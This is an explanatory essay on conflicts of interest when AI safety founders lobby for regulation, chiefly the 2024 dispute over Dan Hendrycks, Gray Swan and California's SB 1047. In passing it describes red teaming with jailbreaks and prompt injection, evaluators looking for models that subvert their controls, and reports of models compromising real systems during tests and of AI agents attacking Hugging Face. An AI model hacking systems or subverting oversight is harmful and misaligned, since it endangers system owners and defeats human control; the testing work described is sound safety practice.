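# Commercial conflicts of interest when AI safety entrepreneurs advocate regulation

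## AI safety companies and the people who campaign for safety laws

A law that requires AI developers to test their models, or to let outsiders check them, creates customers for companies that sell those services. The people who know this work best often sell it, and often they also argue for the law. Critics call this a conflict of interest, meaning that a secondary interest, such as money, could improperly influence a person's judgment about a duty they owe to others. Assessing that charge requires knowing what these companies sell and who already buys it without being required to by law.

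### What the companies sell

The most basic product is the evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Irregular, a security company, tests hacking ability. It puts a model in a controlled simulation and measures how useful the model would be to an attacker and how well it withstands attacks. According to Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, OpenAI cites the results in its system cards (the documents a developer publishes with a new model to describe its risks), and Irregular has raised $80 million and earns millions a year. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had compromised real computer systems during Irregular's tests. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding that had left the test machines open to the internet.

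Red teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses before others do. Unlike an evaluation, which produces a measurement, it searches for a single prompt that works. Alice, an Israeli firm whose clients include Anthropic, Google and Cohere, red-teams models before their release, as Dina (2026) describes in *Schwartz: 'There are infinite ways to break an AI'*. Its researchers try jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, and prompt injection, which plants commands in a web page or file that the model will read. After release, the businesses that use the model run their own simulated attacks, mostly to check whether it leaks their data.

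A guardrail is software that filters or blocks harmful inputs, outputs or actions while an AI system is running. Gray Swan, a company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, sells one called Cygnal, which enforces rules written by the customer. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), which announces a $40 million funding round, also describes an automated red-teaming tool and a standing contest in which more than 15,000 people attack AI models. Gray Swan uses the records of those attacks to train both Cygnal and the red-teaming tool. A guardrail has a commercial advantage over a test because the seller can charge for it as long as the customer's system runs, whereas a test ends with a report.

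An audit is an outside party's check of a developer's safety claims or practices against a stated standard. Embedded evaluation is a similar practice at frontier AI developers, in which outsiders work inside a developer with much the same access as its employees. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo, a company that studies whether AI models deceive their overseers, will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert their own controls. Under Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Apollo calls these principles a minimal starting point, so the stated standard that an audit needs is still limited.

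The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has written a standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and also offers audits and insurance for them. In the audits, testers try to make an agent leak data or act dangerously. The insurance covers liability if the agent does harm anyway. Reinsurance News reported that the audit result determines the price of the cover and whether a customer can get it at all. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, expected the market for such insurance to reach $500 billion by 2030. This forecast is not reliable evidence of the market's size, because it came from a founder on the day of the company's launch.

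### Who buys without a legal duty

Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that federal testing of advanced models in the United States was still voluntary in September 2026. Developers buy tests anyway, because they would rather learn of a failure before the public does and because an outsider's name in a system card is more credible than the developer's own word. Kvist compares this to car crash tests, which are run by independent bodies rather than by carmakers such as Toyota.

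Ordinary businesses have plainer motives. If an AI sales agent exposed customers' personal details, or a finance assistant misquoted the tax rules, somebody would have to pay for the damage. When Nat Friedman, who led the investment in AIUC, was head of GitHub, customers hesitated over its coding assistant because of the intellectual property risks, Goldman reported. A certificate or an insurance policy helps persuade a customer's lawyers to approve such a purchase. Gray Swan counted more than 20 customers in May 2026, and *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* (Alspach, 2026) described "surging demand" for products that secure AI applications and agents.

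A safety company can survive without a mandate, meaning a legal duty to buy, perform or submit to something, so a founder who supports one is not necessarily trying to keep the firm alive. But voluntary demand still depends partly on the law. Link lists tightening regulation among the reasons that unsecured AI is getting more expensive to deploy, and AIUC built its standard partly on the European Union's AI Act. Some customers are presumably buying ahead of rules they expect, and the audit laws of 2025 and 2026 give them reason to expect more.

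### The roles one advocate can hold

A founder with equity owns part of the company. An adviser occasionally helps it in return for cash, a small amount of equity or nothing. A nonprofit director sits on the board of a charity or campaign group and owes loyalty to its mission, while an expert witness owes legislators an honest account of a technical subject. None of these roles is suspect on its own, but the same people tend to hold more than one of them.

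Two of the witnesses at a Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents, held on September 30, 2026, had ties to the same AI safety company, Apollo. Marius Hobbhahn, its founder and chief executive, describes testifying in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads a small research nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, gave the testimony published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026). In January, Apollo had named him its first "mission director", a board member independent of the company and its funders who may put the mission ahead of other considerations (Apollo Research, 2026). That role is very different from a founder's stake, but it is a seat on the board of the company Hobbhahn runs. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) comes from the same hearing, where Painter spoke as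 president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

Hobbhahn's position was the more commercial one, because he spoke to senators as the head of a prospective supplier. A day before the hearing, Apollo Research had published *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), in which it said it had been taking steps to become such an evaluator itself. The pilot with OpenAI followed seven weeks later. Apollo was open about its plans, and its argument may well be right, since a test of the finished model comes too late to catch problems that arise during development.

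California also lets outsiders sponsor bills. In Congress, the sponsor of a bill is the legislator who introduces it. California calls that legislator the author, and the California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* defines the sponsor as the legislator, private individual or group "who develops a measure and advocates its passage." In practice, the sponsor is usually an outside organization. LeBov and Micheli (2023), in *Sponsoring a Bill in the California Legislature*, warn fellow lobbyists that a sponsor and its lobbyist effectively become an adjunct of the legislator's staff. The public may never learn who sponsored a bill, because naming the sponsor is optional, and staffers and lobbyists said privately that legislators often refuse to do it. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, once went through thousands of pieces of legislation and found few with a declared sponsor.

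In July 2024, a public dispute broke out over Dan Hendrycks campaigning for SB 1047, a California safety bill, while he held a stake in Gray Swan.

### Equity, charities and lobbying arms

Startup equity is part-ownership of a young company whose shares are not publicly traded. Founders hold shares from the beginning but usually must stay several years to keep them all. Employees and advisers more often get options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Holders can rarely sell before another company buys the startup or it lists on a stock exchange, and for many startups neither happens.

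Until then a stake has only a paper value, which is the holder's percentage multiplied by what investors last agreed the whole company was worth. Reports of that worth can differ. When Alice raised $140 million in August 2026, its chief executive valued the company at close to $1 billion and the Israeli press put it at $700 million to $800 million, Dina reported. One percent of Alice was therefore worth almost $10 million by the chief executive's figure and $7 million to $8 million by the press's. New investment also dilutes existing stakes. If new investors end up with a fifth of a company, a 1 percent stake shrinks to 0.8 percent, though it may be worth more because the company is richer.

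Equity matters in policy debates because its price depends partly on the customers investors think a startup may have in five years. The prospect of a law that would bring in customers can therefore raise the value of a stake before anyone signs a contract, while a fixed salary or consulting fee stays the same.

Much of the campaigning runs through nonprofits, and US tax law limits how much some of them can lobby. Research charities fall under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but the charity must stay out of election campaigns and keep lobbying to an insubstantial part of its activities. A 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organization may lobby without limit so long as the lobbying serves its purpose, but gifts to it are generally not deductible. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025) sets out these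 rules for Congress. A group that wants both advantages commonly runs a charity for research and a 501(c)(4) for lobbying.

Most charities are subject to a vague, case-by-case test of whether their lobbying is insubstantial. A charity can instead choose a numerical limit on its lobbying: 20 percent of the first $500,000 it spends in a year, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000, and 5 percent of the rest, with the total limit capped at $1 million. A charity with a budget of $2 million could spend $250,000 on lobbying before it owed a 25 percent tax on the excess. Testimony that a legislature has officially requested generally does not count as lobbying, so a charity's researcher can give evidence on a bill at the legislature's request without using any of the allowance.

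These limits are based on an organization's spending and activity, so they do not count a director's shares in a company that the bill would help. Outsiders also cannot learn much from the public filings about who pays for a campaign. Charities with many donors report the names of large donors to the tax authorities but can redact them in the published version, and a 501(c)(4) reports the amounts without the names.

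### Why the roles overlap so often

The pool of experts is small. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been close-knit, and that people from the leading labs are well placed to judge what models can do. Some White House officials and AI executives think this makes the existing evaluators too close to the companies they would police. They cite METR, which investigated an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and has said it takes no funding from frontier labs.

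Kvist, a founder of AIUC, was an early hire at Anthropic, and another founder, Rajiv Dattani, had been chief operating officer of METR. Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, invested in AIUC.

Safety research also turns into a business fairly easily. Gray Swan's founders, Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, had spent more than a decade studying how AI systems fail under attack, and the company sells defenses against those failures. Apollo Research began under a nonprofit and announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as shareholder returns. The new company bought the research assets from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside firm. Apollo said that demand for its evaluations was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. Luthien, another safety nonprofit that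 has made the change, said that it had joined a startup program that required a for-profit structure and that grants were arriving more slowly than the market was moving.

Hobbhahn made the general argument in a personal essay, *The case for AGI safety products* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of work). He compares safety research to solar power, which moved from universities to companies once the main obstacle was manufacturing at scale rather than science. He also argues that private capital moves faster than philanthropy and that safety could become a huge market, like IT security, which now accounts for 5 to 10 percent of global IT spending. As he acknowledges, his case depends on what customers pay for being close to what reduces extreme risks. Otherwise, he writes, "you get pulled sideways and trade safety progress for short-term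 profits." He thinks monitoring software probably meets this condition, but concedes that nobody has yet verified this in practice.

According to *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research was testing frontier models in partnership with their developers and had a monitoring product, Watcher, for companies that use AI coding agents. Its governance team was also working out policy responses to the loss of human control over AI. Apollo was about to open an office in Washington because the US government was taking more interest in its work.

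## The 2024 dispute over Dan Hendrycks, Gray Swan and California's SB 1047

Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher, founded and directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that warns AI could cause human extinction. In 2024 he campaigned for SB 1047, a California bill meant to prevent catastrophes involving very large AI models, and CAIS's lobbying arm was one of the bill's three sponsors. In July, Gray Swan, a company he had co-founded, launched products that test and protect AI models. Critics accused him of promoting a law that would bring customers to his own company. Nine days after the launch, Gray Swan announced that he would give up his entire stake.

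Judging the accusation requires knowing what the bill demanded at each stage, because lawmakers kept rewriting it. *Bill Texts* (2024), a list from the legislative tracking service LegiScan, shows twelve versions between February 7 and September 3, 2024. The most important change for this dispute came in June, when lawmakers added a legal duty to hire an outside auditor.

### What the bill required, and of whom

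Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, was the bill's author. The version that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), covered AI models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by giving a covered model a large amount of further training, at a cost of more than $10 million. *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a June 18 hearing of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, estimated that training the most advanced models of the time had taken roughly a tenth of the 10²⁶ operations. The bill would therefore have applied to nobody at first, and later to the few developers that could afford such training.

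Those developers would have done most of the safety work themselves. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, make sure it could be shut down, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for "critical harms". These included mass deaths from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause such harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. An outside auditor would have checked each year whether the developer had met these duties. Within these broad requirements, developers would have designed the details of their own protocols,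 according to *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank.

SB 1047 did not require developers to buy testing tools or guardrails, but a cautious developer would have had reasons to. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. A court deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care would have considered how rigorous its testing was and how its safety protocol compared with those of similar developers, so test results from a respected outsider would have been useful evidence.

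### The sponsors and Hendrycks' campaign

CAIS was already well known when the bill appeared. In May 2023 it published a one-sentence statement, signed by the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Pirate Wires (2024), the technology publication that later set out the case against Hendrycks, reported that CAIS had received around $10 million in grants from the foundation Open Philanthropy.

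Because charities can do only limited lobbying, CAIS set up a separate organization, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Nathan Calvin, the fund's senior policy counsel, said on a podcast in May 2024 that CAIS did this partly because of inquiries from policymakers, including Wiener. Calvin said Wiener had announced in mid-2023 that he wanted to legislate on AI risks, and then asked the sponsors for help working out the details. The other two sponsors were Encode Justice, a youth organization, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive nonprofit. An account of the campaign on the blog Astral Codex Ten, which relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, credits the progressive group with one of the bill's side provisions, a public computing cluster for researchers.

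Pirate Wires wrote that the Action Fund had written the bill "in all but name". Calvin said the fund gave technical advice, while Wiener and his staff made the final decision on everything that went in. These accounts differ less than they seem to, because California sponsors work closely with a legislator's staff, and the fund could have supplied much of the wording while leaving the decisions to Wiener. The published versions don't show who wrote which clause. Calvin's account suggests that Wiener was interested before the fund got involved, which makes it less likely that Hendrycks thought up the bill to help a business.

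His personal share in the drafting is also hard to establish. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, wrote that he had played a big role in it, while Pirate Wires said only that he appeared to have been deeply involved. His public campaigning is much better documented. Shortly after Wiener introduced the bill in February, Hendrycks posted a long thread explaining and defending its provisions. The thread linked to a page, paid for by the Action Fund, that urged visitors to contact their state legislators. Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (2024), published on June 5, described him as one of the plan's chief backers. It identified him as director of CAIS and safety adviser to xAI but did not mention Gray Swan, which had not yet launched.

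On July 2, Hendrycks testified for the bill before the Assembly Judiciary Committee. According to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), each side could bring two main witnesses, who had about two minutes each, and anyone else could give only a name, an organization and a position, so he cannot have said much. Gray Swan was still operating without publicity and would do so for another two weeks, so legislators were unlikely to know about his stake unless he told them. His later divestment could not remedy that, because they had already heard his testimony.

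### When the audit became mandatory

The history of the audit clause gives little support to the simplest form of the accusation, that Hendrycks' side wrote a bill requiring audits so that his company could sell them.

The California Legislature's June 5 text of SB 1047 required a developer to ensure that its staff followed the safety protocol. One way was to conduct audits, "including through third parties as appropriate". A proposed state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have set up an "optional" scheme to accredit outside auditors. A developer that judged outside auditors unnecessary could have relied on its own staff.

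The Assembly's privacy committee, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, made this mandatory. Under its amendments, starting January 1, 2028, a developer would need a certificate of compliance from an accredited outside auditor before using or releasing a covered model. At the hearing, Wiener accepted the amendments outlined in the committee's analysis, according to a transcript published by CalMatters. The amended bill is dated June 20, less than four weeks before Gray Swan's launch.

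By August 22 the mandate had grown. It would start on January 1, 2026, two years earlier than before, and developers would have to hire an auditor every year, though the auditor no longer had to be accredited. Auditors would follow best practices for their trade and later the state's own rules, which were not due until January 1, 2027. The first audits could therefore have taken place before the state had any rules on audit methods or auditor independence. An auditor that broke the law intentionally or recklessly would have risked a fine of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, up to a total of $10 million for related violations. The August version was clearly better than the June one for a company hoping to enter the auditing business, because work would start sooner and require no accreditation. Lawmakers made the change in one of three rounds of amendments, dated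 July 3, August 19 and August 22, so it may have come before or after Hendrycks announced his divestment.

Nobody is on record as asking for the mandatory audit. Committee staff presented it as the committee's own amendment and gave no specific reason for it. They gave more detail about other parts of the bill, quoting the California Chamber of Commerce's objection to an exemption they removed and giving the explanation that the bill's author and sponsors offered for another exemption they narrowed. The passages they quoted from the letters of the Action Fund and Encode Justice do not mention audits. By contrast, Brookings reported that Anthropic had requested a major later amendment, which stopped the attorney general from suing before harm was imminent.

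This does not prove that the Action Fund had no role in adding the audit mandate. Wiener thanked the committee's chair and staff for working "very intensively" on the bill, and a sponsor could easily have made suggestions during that work without any public record. Still, the claim that Hendrycks or his organization put the mandate into the bill is a guess. Hendrycks had also defended the bill in public for months while it left outside audits optional, which would be odd if his aim was to make them compulsory.

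This history does not rule out a different version of the accusation. The June 5 text, which the sponsors had helped to shape, already included the duties to test models and install safeguards. Gray Swan sold a testing tool, so it could have benefited from those duties even without the audit clause.

### The launch and the Pirate Wires article

Gray Swan launched publicly on July 16 with two products. Shade tested AI models by attacking them automatically, and Cygnet was a language model the company had hardened against such attacks. By the next day, Hendrycks was responding online to people who said he had a conflict of interest.

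The Pirate Wires article, published on July 19, called Gray Swan "an AI safety compliance company". It argued that Hendrycks could make money from the market the bill would create, and could acquire "outsized power" over the AI sector if his company's tools became the standard for judging whether a model was safe. The article cited no evidence that money had influenced his views.

The bill offers little support for the argument about power. The June 5 version did give some outside testers legal weight. Developers could exempt a model from most of the rules by showing that it lacked dangerous capabilities, but the exemption failed if they ignored a foreseeable risk. Foreseeable risks included any that had already come to light through a testing organization cited by the Frontier Model Division or the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body. A company such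 as Gray Swan could have hoped to become one of those organizations, but the privacy committee deleted the arrangement in June, before the launch. The final bill still required developers to consider industry best practices and guidance from federal agencies, the state and "other reputable standard-setting organizations". Gray Swan's methods might have become a best practice, but no clause gave the company any authority over other developers.

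Pirate Wires also pointed to a contract worth about £129,000 under which Gray Swan would supply the British government with safeguards and measurements of AI models' hacking ability. It argued that this put the company close to regulators and in a good position to promote a similar law in Britain. That argument is speculation about a law that did not exist. The contract is better evidence that a government was willing to pay for Gray Swan's work without a law requiring it.

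The publication later corrected the article twice. It withdrew the claim that the Frontier Model Division could designate outside auditors, explaining that the bill merely allowed third-party audits and compliance partners. The original claim was less wrong than the correction implies, because under the privacy committee's amendments the Division would have accredited auditors and developers would have had to use an accredited one. By August 22, the bill no longer included that arrangement.

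The other correction concerned the origin of the Action Fund. Calvin told Pirate Wires that CAIS had created it after Wiener "approached us about being a co-sponsor." Pirate Wires compared this with his remarks on the podcast and concluded that Wiener had contacted CAIS, CAIS had set up the fund, and Wiener had then asked the fund to co-sponsor. This differs slightly from Calvin's account, but in both versions Wiener made the first approach.

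### Hendrycks' replies and the company's statement

In his replies, Hendrycks described himself as an adviser, but Gray Swan's website listed him as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor", as Pirate Wires noted. His description was accurate but left out "co-founder", which more strongly suggests a large stake. In its July 25 statement, Gray Swan (2024) also called him "one of our advisors", but the statement's title referred to "Our Founding Team", and the only change it announced concerned him. He had a financial stake, and an outsider who heard "adviser" would probably not have guessed it.

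Hendrycks's more substantial argument was that the bill's audits would resemble those of the accounting firm PwC. Auditors, he wrote, would check "did you actually do the stuff you said you did", not whether a developer's testing had been good enough. He added that Gray Swan did not plan to offer the kind of audits the bill required, and that he was not involved in such work there or anywhere else.

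The final text mostly supports Hendrycks's description. The auditor's report had to assess the developer's steps to comply, list any breaches, and examine internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority. Brookings also called it a compliance audit. But the two kinds of audit overlap more than Hendrycks suggested. The developer had a duty to take reasonable care over safeguards, and it is hard to see how an auditor could confirm that without forming some opinion on whether the safeguards and their tests were adequate.

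Pirate Wires called Hendrycks's comments "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst". Its main objection was that an accounting firm can audit only what somebody has already measured. A developer would need test results to show the auditor, and a tool like Gray Swan's Shade could produce them, so the company could profit from the bill without auditing anyone.

This was the critics' best argument, and Hendrycks' distinction between kinds of audit did not answer it, but it needs some limits. The bill gave rich potential customers a new legal reason to test carefully, which created possible demand for tools like Shade. It did not direct any of that demand to Gray Swan, because a developer could have met its testing duties with its own staff, a competitor's product or free software. Nor did the bill require companies to use auditing tools, although Goldman later summarized the critics as alleging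 that it would.

Pirate Wires had also complained that Hendrycks spoke only of Gray Swan's intentions and plans, which a company can change. Gray Swan addressed this in its July 25 statement, declaring that it was not and would not become "an AI compliance auditing company", and that it would not design products to satisfy the bill's auditing requirements. It took no position on SB 1047 but did not discourage employees from expressing their own views. Consistent with this, the public list of the bill's supporters in June includes other AI safety organizations, such as FAR AI and Redwood Research, but not Gray Swan. Its absence is weak evidence, however, because a company in stealth was unlikely to sign up.

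Gray Swan also said that its business model was "independent from the provisions of the bill". It wanted to sell to AI developers of every size, which is a fair but incomplete reply, since SB 1047 would have covered only the very largest. Those developers also had the most money to spend on safety testing, so the company could honestly have planned to succeed without the bill and still have done better with it. Its promise about audits was more precise, so outsiders can check it more easily.

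### The divestment

Gray Swan said Hendrycks had decided to sell or otherwise give up his whole financial stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict". He would stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity. Goldman reported that Hendrycks announced the same on X. The company did not concede that there had been an actual conflict.

Gray Swan did not disclose the size or value of the stake, when Hendrycks would divest it, or who would receive it. Any of three transfers would count as divesting his entire stake. If he sold his shares to an investor, he may have kept whatever value the prospect of regulation had already added to them. If he gave them to CAIS, the organization he runs would have taken over his interest in Gray Swan's success. Returning them to the company for nothing would have removed the conflict of interest most completely, but it would also have cost him the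 most.

The much-repeated figure of $20 million overstates what Hendrycks gave up. Astral Codex Ten wrote that he had given away about that much in AI company equity after "trolls" tried to present it as a conflict of interest. After readers objected, the blog added a footnote saying that his stake in Gray Swan "wasn't worth anywhere near that amount". The $20 million was equity in xAI that Hendrycks says he was offered and turned down, so the figure rests on his own account.

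The xAI equity would also have been a different kind of interest, because xAI trained its own large models and SB 1047 could have imposed costs on it. A shareholder would have had a financial reason to oppose the bill or want it weakened, although Musk endorsed it. Hendrycks's refusal of that equity suggests that he cared less about money than his critics assumed, but it doesn't show what he stood to gain from Gray Swan.

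If Hendrycks completed the divestment and kept no right to future payments, giving up his shares ended his financial interest in Gray Swan from then on, but he continued to advise the company. Divestment also could not settle the other half of Pirate Wires' argument, about influence over safety standards, because an unpaid adviser can have that influence as easily as a shareholder.

### The veto and what came after

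In May the Senate approved an early version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1. The legislature passed the final bill at the end of August, by 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. Opposition had grown over the summer, but technology investors and trade groups with interests of their own were campaigning hard against the bill, and there is no sign that the dispute over Gray Swan moved many votes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In the part of his veto message that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he complained that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security.

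Six weeks later Hendrycks became an adviser to Scale AI, which prepares the data other companies use to train their models and was then valued at $14 billion. He said that he had no equity in it, "as with other advisory roles", and that the job paid $12 a year, compared with $1 at xAI.

Hendrycks's new post at Scale AI could have created another conflict of interest. He said that he and the company had spent the previous year working together on research and on evaluating the safety and capabilities of models, and a law that required evaluations might bring work to a company with that expertise. But he was paid $12 a year, so he had no financial reason to care whether it did. His remark in November is also the best evidence that he divested from Gray Swan, which had said in July only that he had decided to. If he was still advising Gray Swan in November, the remark meant that he no longer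 held shares in it. Gray Swan is a private company, so outsiders cannot look up its shareholders and have to take his word for it.

Gray Swan did well without SB 1047. In May 2026, it raised $40 million from investors led by Wing Venture Capital and Madrona. Link wrote in the company's announcement that eleven recent system cards for frontier models had cited Gray Swan's evaluations, including cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, the sort of developers the bill targeted. According to Link, its benchmarks had become part of the safety checks that developers run before releasing their most advanced models. The company was also expanding beyond AI developers, and had built its guardrail into the systems of Snowflake, a data storage company.

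That record supports the claim that Gray Swan's business did not depend on the bill, since the largest developers bought its tests when no California law required them to. It also shows that the critics understood the product correctly, because checking a model for dangerous behavior before release is very close to what SB 1047 would have required. If Newsom had signed the bill, Gray Swan would have sold to much the same customers, with a legal duty to test as an added selling point.

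Judging by its 2026 products, Gray Swan has kept its promise never to become a compliance auditor, since none of them certifies that a developer has obeyed a law. The company has used regulation in its marketing, as Link's remark about tightening rules shows. This doesn't break the promise, because the 2024 statement concerned compliance auditing and one particular bill. But by telling investors and customers that regulation makes its products more valuable, Gray Swan has accepted much of what Pirate Wires said about it in 2024.

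Hendrycks promised to hold no equity and take no pay. Link's announcement names only Fredrikson and Kolter as founders and does not mention Hendrycks, so it does not show whether he still advises Gray Swan. If he kept his promise, he gained nothing from the funding round.

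## What a conflict of interest is, and whether this was one

Pirate Wires wrote that Hendrycks' position could be "a significant conflict of interest", while Gray Swan spoke only of avoiding the appearance of one. Choosing between those descriptions requires an exact definition, but the term is newer and less precise than it sounds. Davis and Johnston write in *Conflict of Interest in Four Professions* that the first court case to use it in roughly today's sense dates from 1949, and that no ordinary English dictionary seems to have had an entry for it before 1971.

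### A situation rather than an act

An influential definition comes from medicine. Thompson (1993), in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, distinguished a person's primary interest, which is whatever their professional duties require them to protect, such as a patient's health or the soundness of a study, from a secondary interest, which is something else they stand to gain. They have a conflict of interest under conditions where the secondary interest tends to unduly influence their judgment about the primary one. A secondary interest is usually legitimate in itself, since doctors have to earn a living. Rules focus on money mainly because it is easier to measure than ambition or friendship.

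In 2009 the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, built on Thompson's work to define a conflict of interest as any situation in which a secondary interest might improperly influence a professional's decisions about a primary one (National Academies, *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*). A doctor who owns shares in a drug company and prescribes its drug therefore has a conflict even if the drug is the best one available. Saying so doesn't accuse the doctor of misconduct. Davis and Johnston explain that lawyers take a similar view and censure a colleague for taking on a client without dealing with a conflict, but not for encountering one.

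According to the National Academies, people accused of a conflict of interest miss the point when they reply, as they often do, that money would never sway them, because outsiders can rarely find out what motivated someone, and a serious attempt would mean prying into that person's private affairs. The person may not know either. *Michael Davis' Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"* discusses an engineering professor whose university wants help awarding research grants while the professor is applying for one. Davis writes that "even you cannot know whose interest you will in fact serve." The professor might judge rival proposals too harshly, or might overcompensate and judge them too kindly.

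Another common reply is that people should judge the decision and ignore who made it. That works better for a bill than for a prescription, because anybody can read a bill. But the text of SB 1047 doesn't show which alternatives its sponsors considered and dropped.

The philosopher Davis has a definition that is easier to use outside medicine. As Dudzinski summarizes it in *Conflict of Interest in the Professions*, a person has a conflict of interest when a relationship requires them to exercise judgment on somebody else's behalf and they have an interest that tends to interfere with doing so properly. A shopper choosing a phone for themselves can be biased without having a conflict of interest. Rodwin's *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* derives a very similar definition from legal usage. Under that definition, a person has a conflict when they have an obligation to serve a party or perform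 a role, and incentives or conflicting loyalties encourage them to breach it.

On all these accounts, a conflict of interest requires a duty and a competing interest. Most of the argument about Hendrycks concerned the interest, which was what Gray Swan could have earned from the bill. It is harder to say what duty he had and to whom he owed it.

### Actual, potential and apparent conflicts

A person has an actual conflict of interest when they have a duty and a competing interest at the same time. In a potential conflict, they have only one of the two but may well acquire the other. For example, the director of a campaigning charity might expect a company that would benefit from the campaign to offer them shares. An apparent conflict is one that a reasonable outsider would take for a conflict of interest, whether or not it is one.

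Davis describes the appearance of a conflict of interest as "something that more information would dispel". Suppose a newspaper reports that a campaigner owns shares in a testing company. If the campaigner sold them a year ago, the conflict was only apparent, and a record of the sale should dispel the suspicion. More information will confirm the suspicion if the campaigner still owns the shares.

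The National Academies object to distinguishing actual from perceived conflicts. The distinction suggests that a conflict becomes actual only when someone's judgment has been distorted, and by then the problem is a different offense, such as malpractice or taking kickbacks. It also lets poorly informed people make accusations based on suspicion alone. Other bodies keep the distinction because people who rely on an expert can't tell whether an apparent conflict is real. The IEEE, a professional society for electrical engineers, tells members to avoid "real or perceived" conflicts, Davis and Johnston report. The IRS's *Form 1023* guidance recommends that charities adopt a conflict policy to help avoid the "appearance or actuality" of private benefit to the people in charge.

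These terms are useful as long as "actual" refers to the situation and not to proven bias. Gray Swan's phrase, "even the appearance of a financial conflict", left open whether an actual conflict existed. To rule one out, the company would have had to show either that the bill could not affect the value of Hendrycks' shares or that he owed no one a duty the shares could interfere with. It argued the first point by saying that its business did not depend on the bill, but it did not address the second.

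### What an advocate owes, and to whom

A judge has to be impartial and a doctor has to put the patient first, but few people expect a lobbyist to have either duty. Nadler and Schulman, in *Lobbying Ethics*, note that the US Constitution protects the right to petition the government, and they describe a common comparison between lobbyists and courtroom lawyers. Both present one side, and somebody else decides. On this view, a founder who tells legislators that his company sells audits and asks them to require audits has an interest but no conflict of interest, because he has not offered them neutral judgment and they know what he wants.

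The way lobbyists use the term fits this view. *Why hospitals hire tobacco lobbyists* (Strickland and Chakravadhanula, 2024) applies it to lobbyists whose clients seem to want opposite things. The D.C. Bar's *Ethics Opinion 344* does treat a lawyer-lobbyist's own financial interests as a possible conflict, but only because the lobbyist might "pull her punches" and let down the client, who can sometimes agree to take that risk. Guidance from the Office of the Integrity Commissioner of Ontario is about the official being lobbied, who has the public duty. A lobbyist who once worked on a politician's campaign may put that politician in a conflict, because the politician may feel obliged to return the favor.

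Thomas Reese, a Jesuit political scientist and former lobbyist whom Nadler and Schulman cite, thinks the courtroom comparison often fails. A court has two equally powerful lawyers and an impartial judge, whereas in a legislature the lobbyist often speaks for powerful interests and nobody speaks for the public. This is a good objection to the idea that advocates may say anything legal, but it doesn't fit SB 1047 well. The bill's opponents included Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, so legislators were not going to hear only from Hendrycks' side.

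City Ethics' *Winter Reading* describes more moderate principles from Georgetown University's Woodstock Center. Under these principles, advocates may take sides, but they should consider how their efforts affect the public and tell policymakers honestly what the proposed policy would do.

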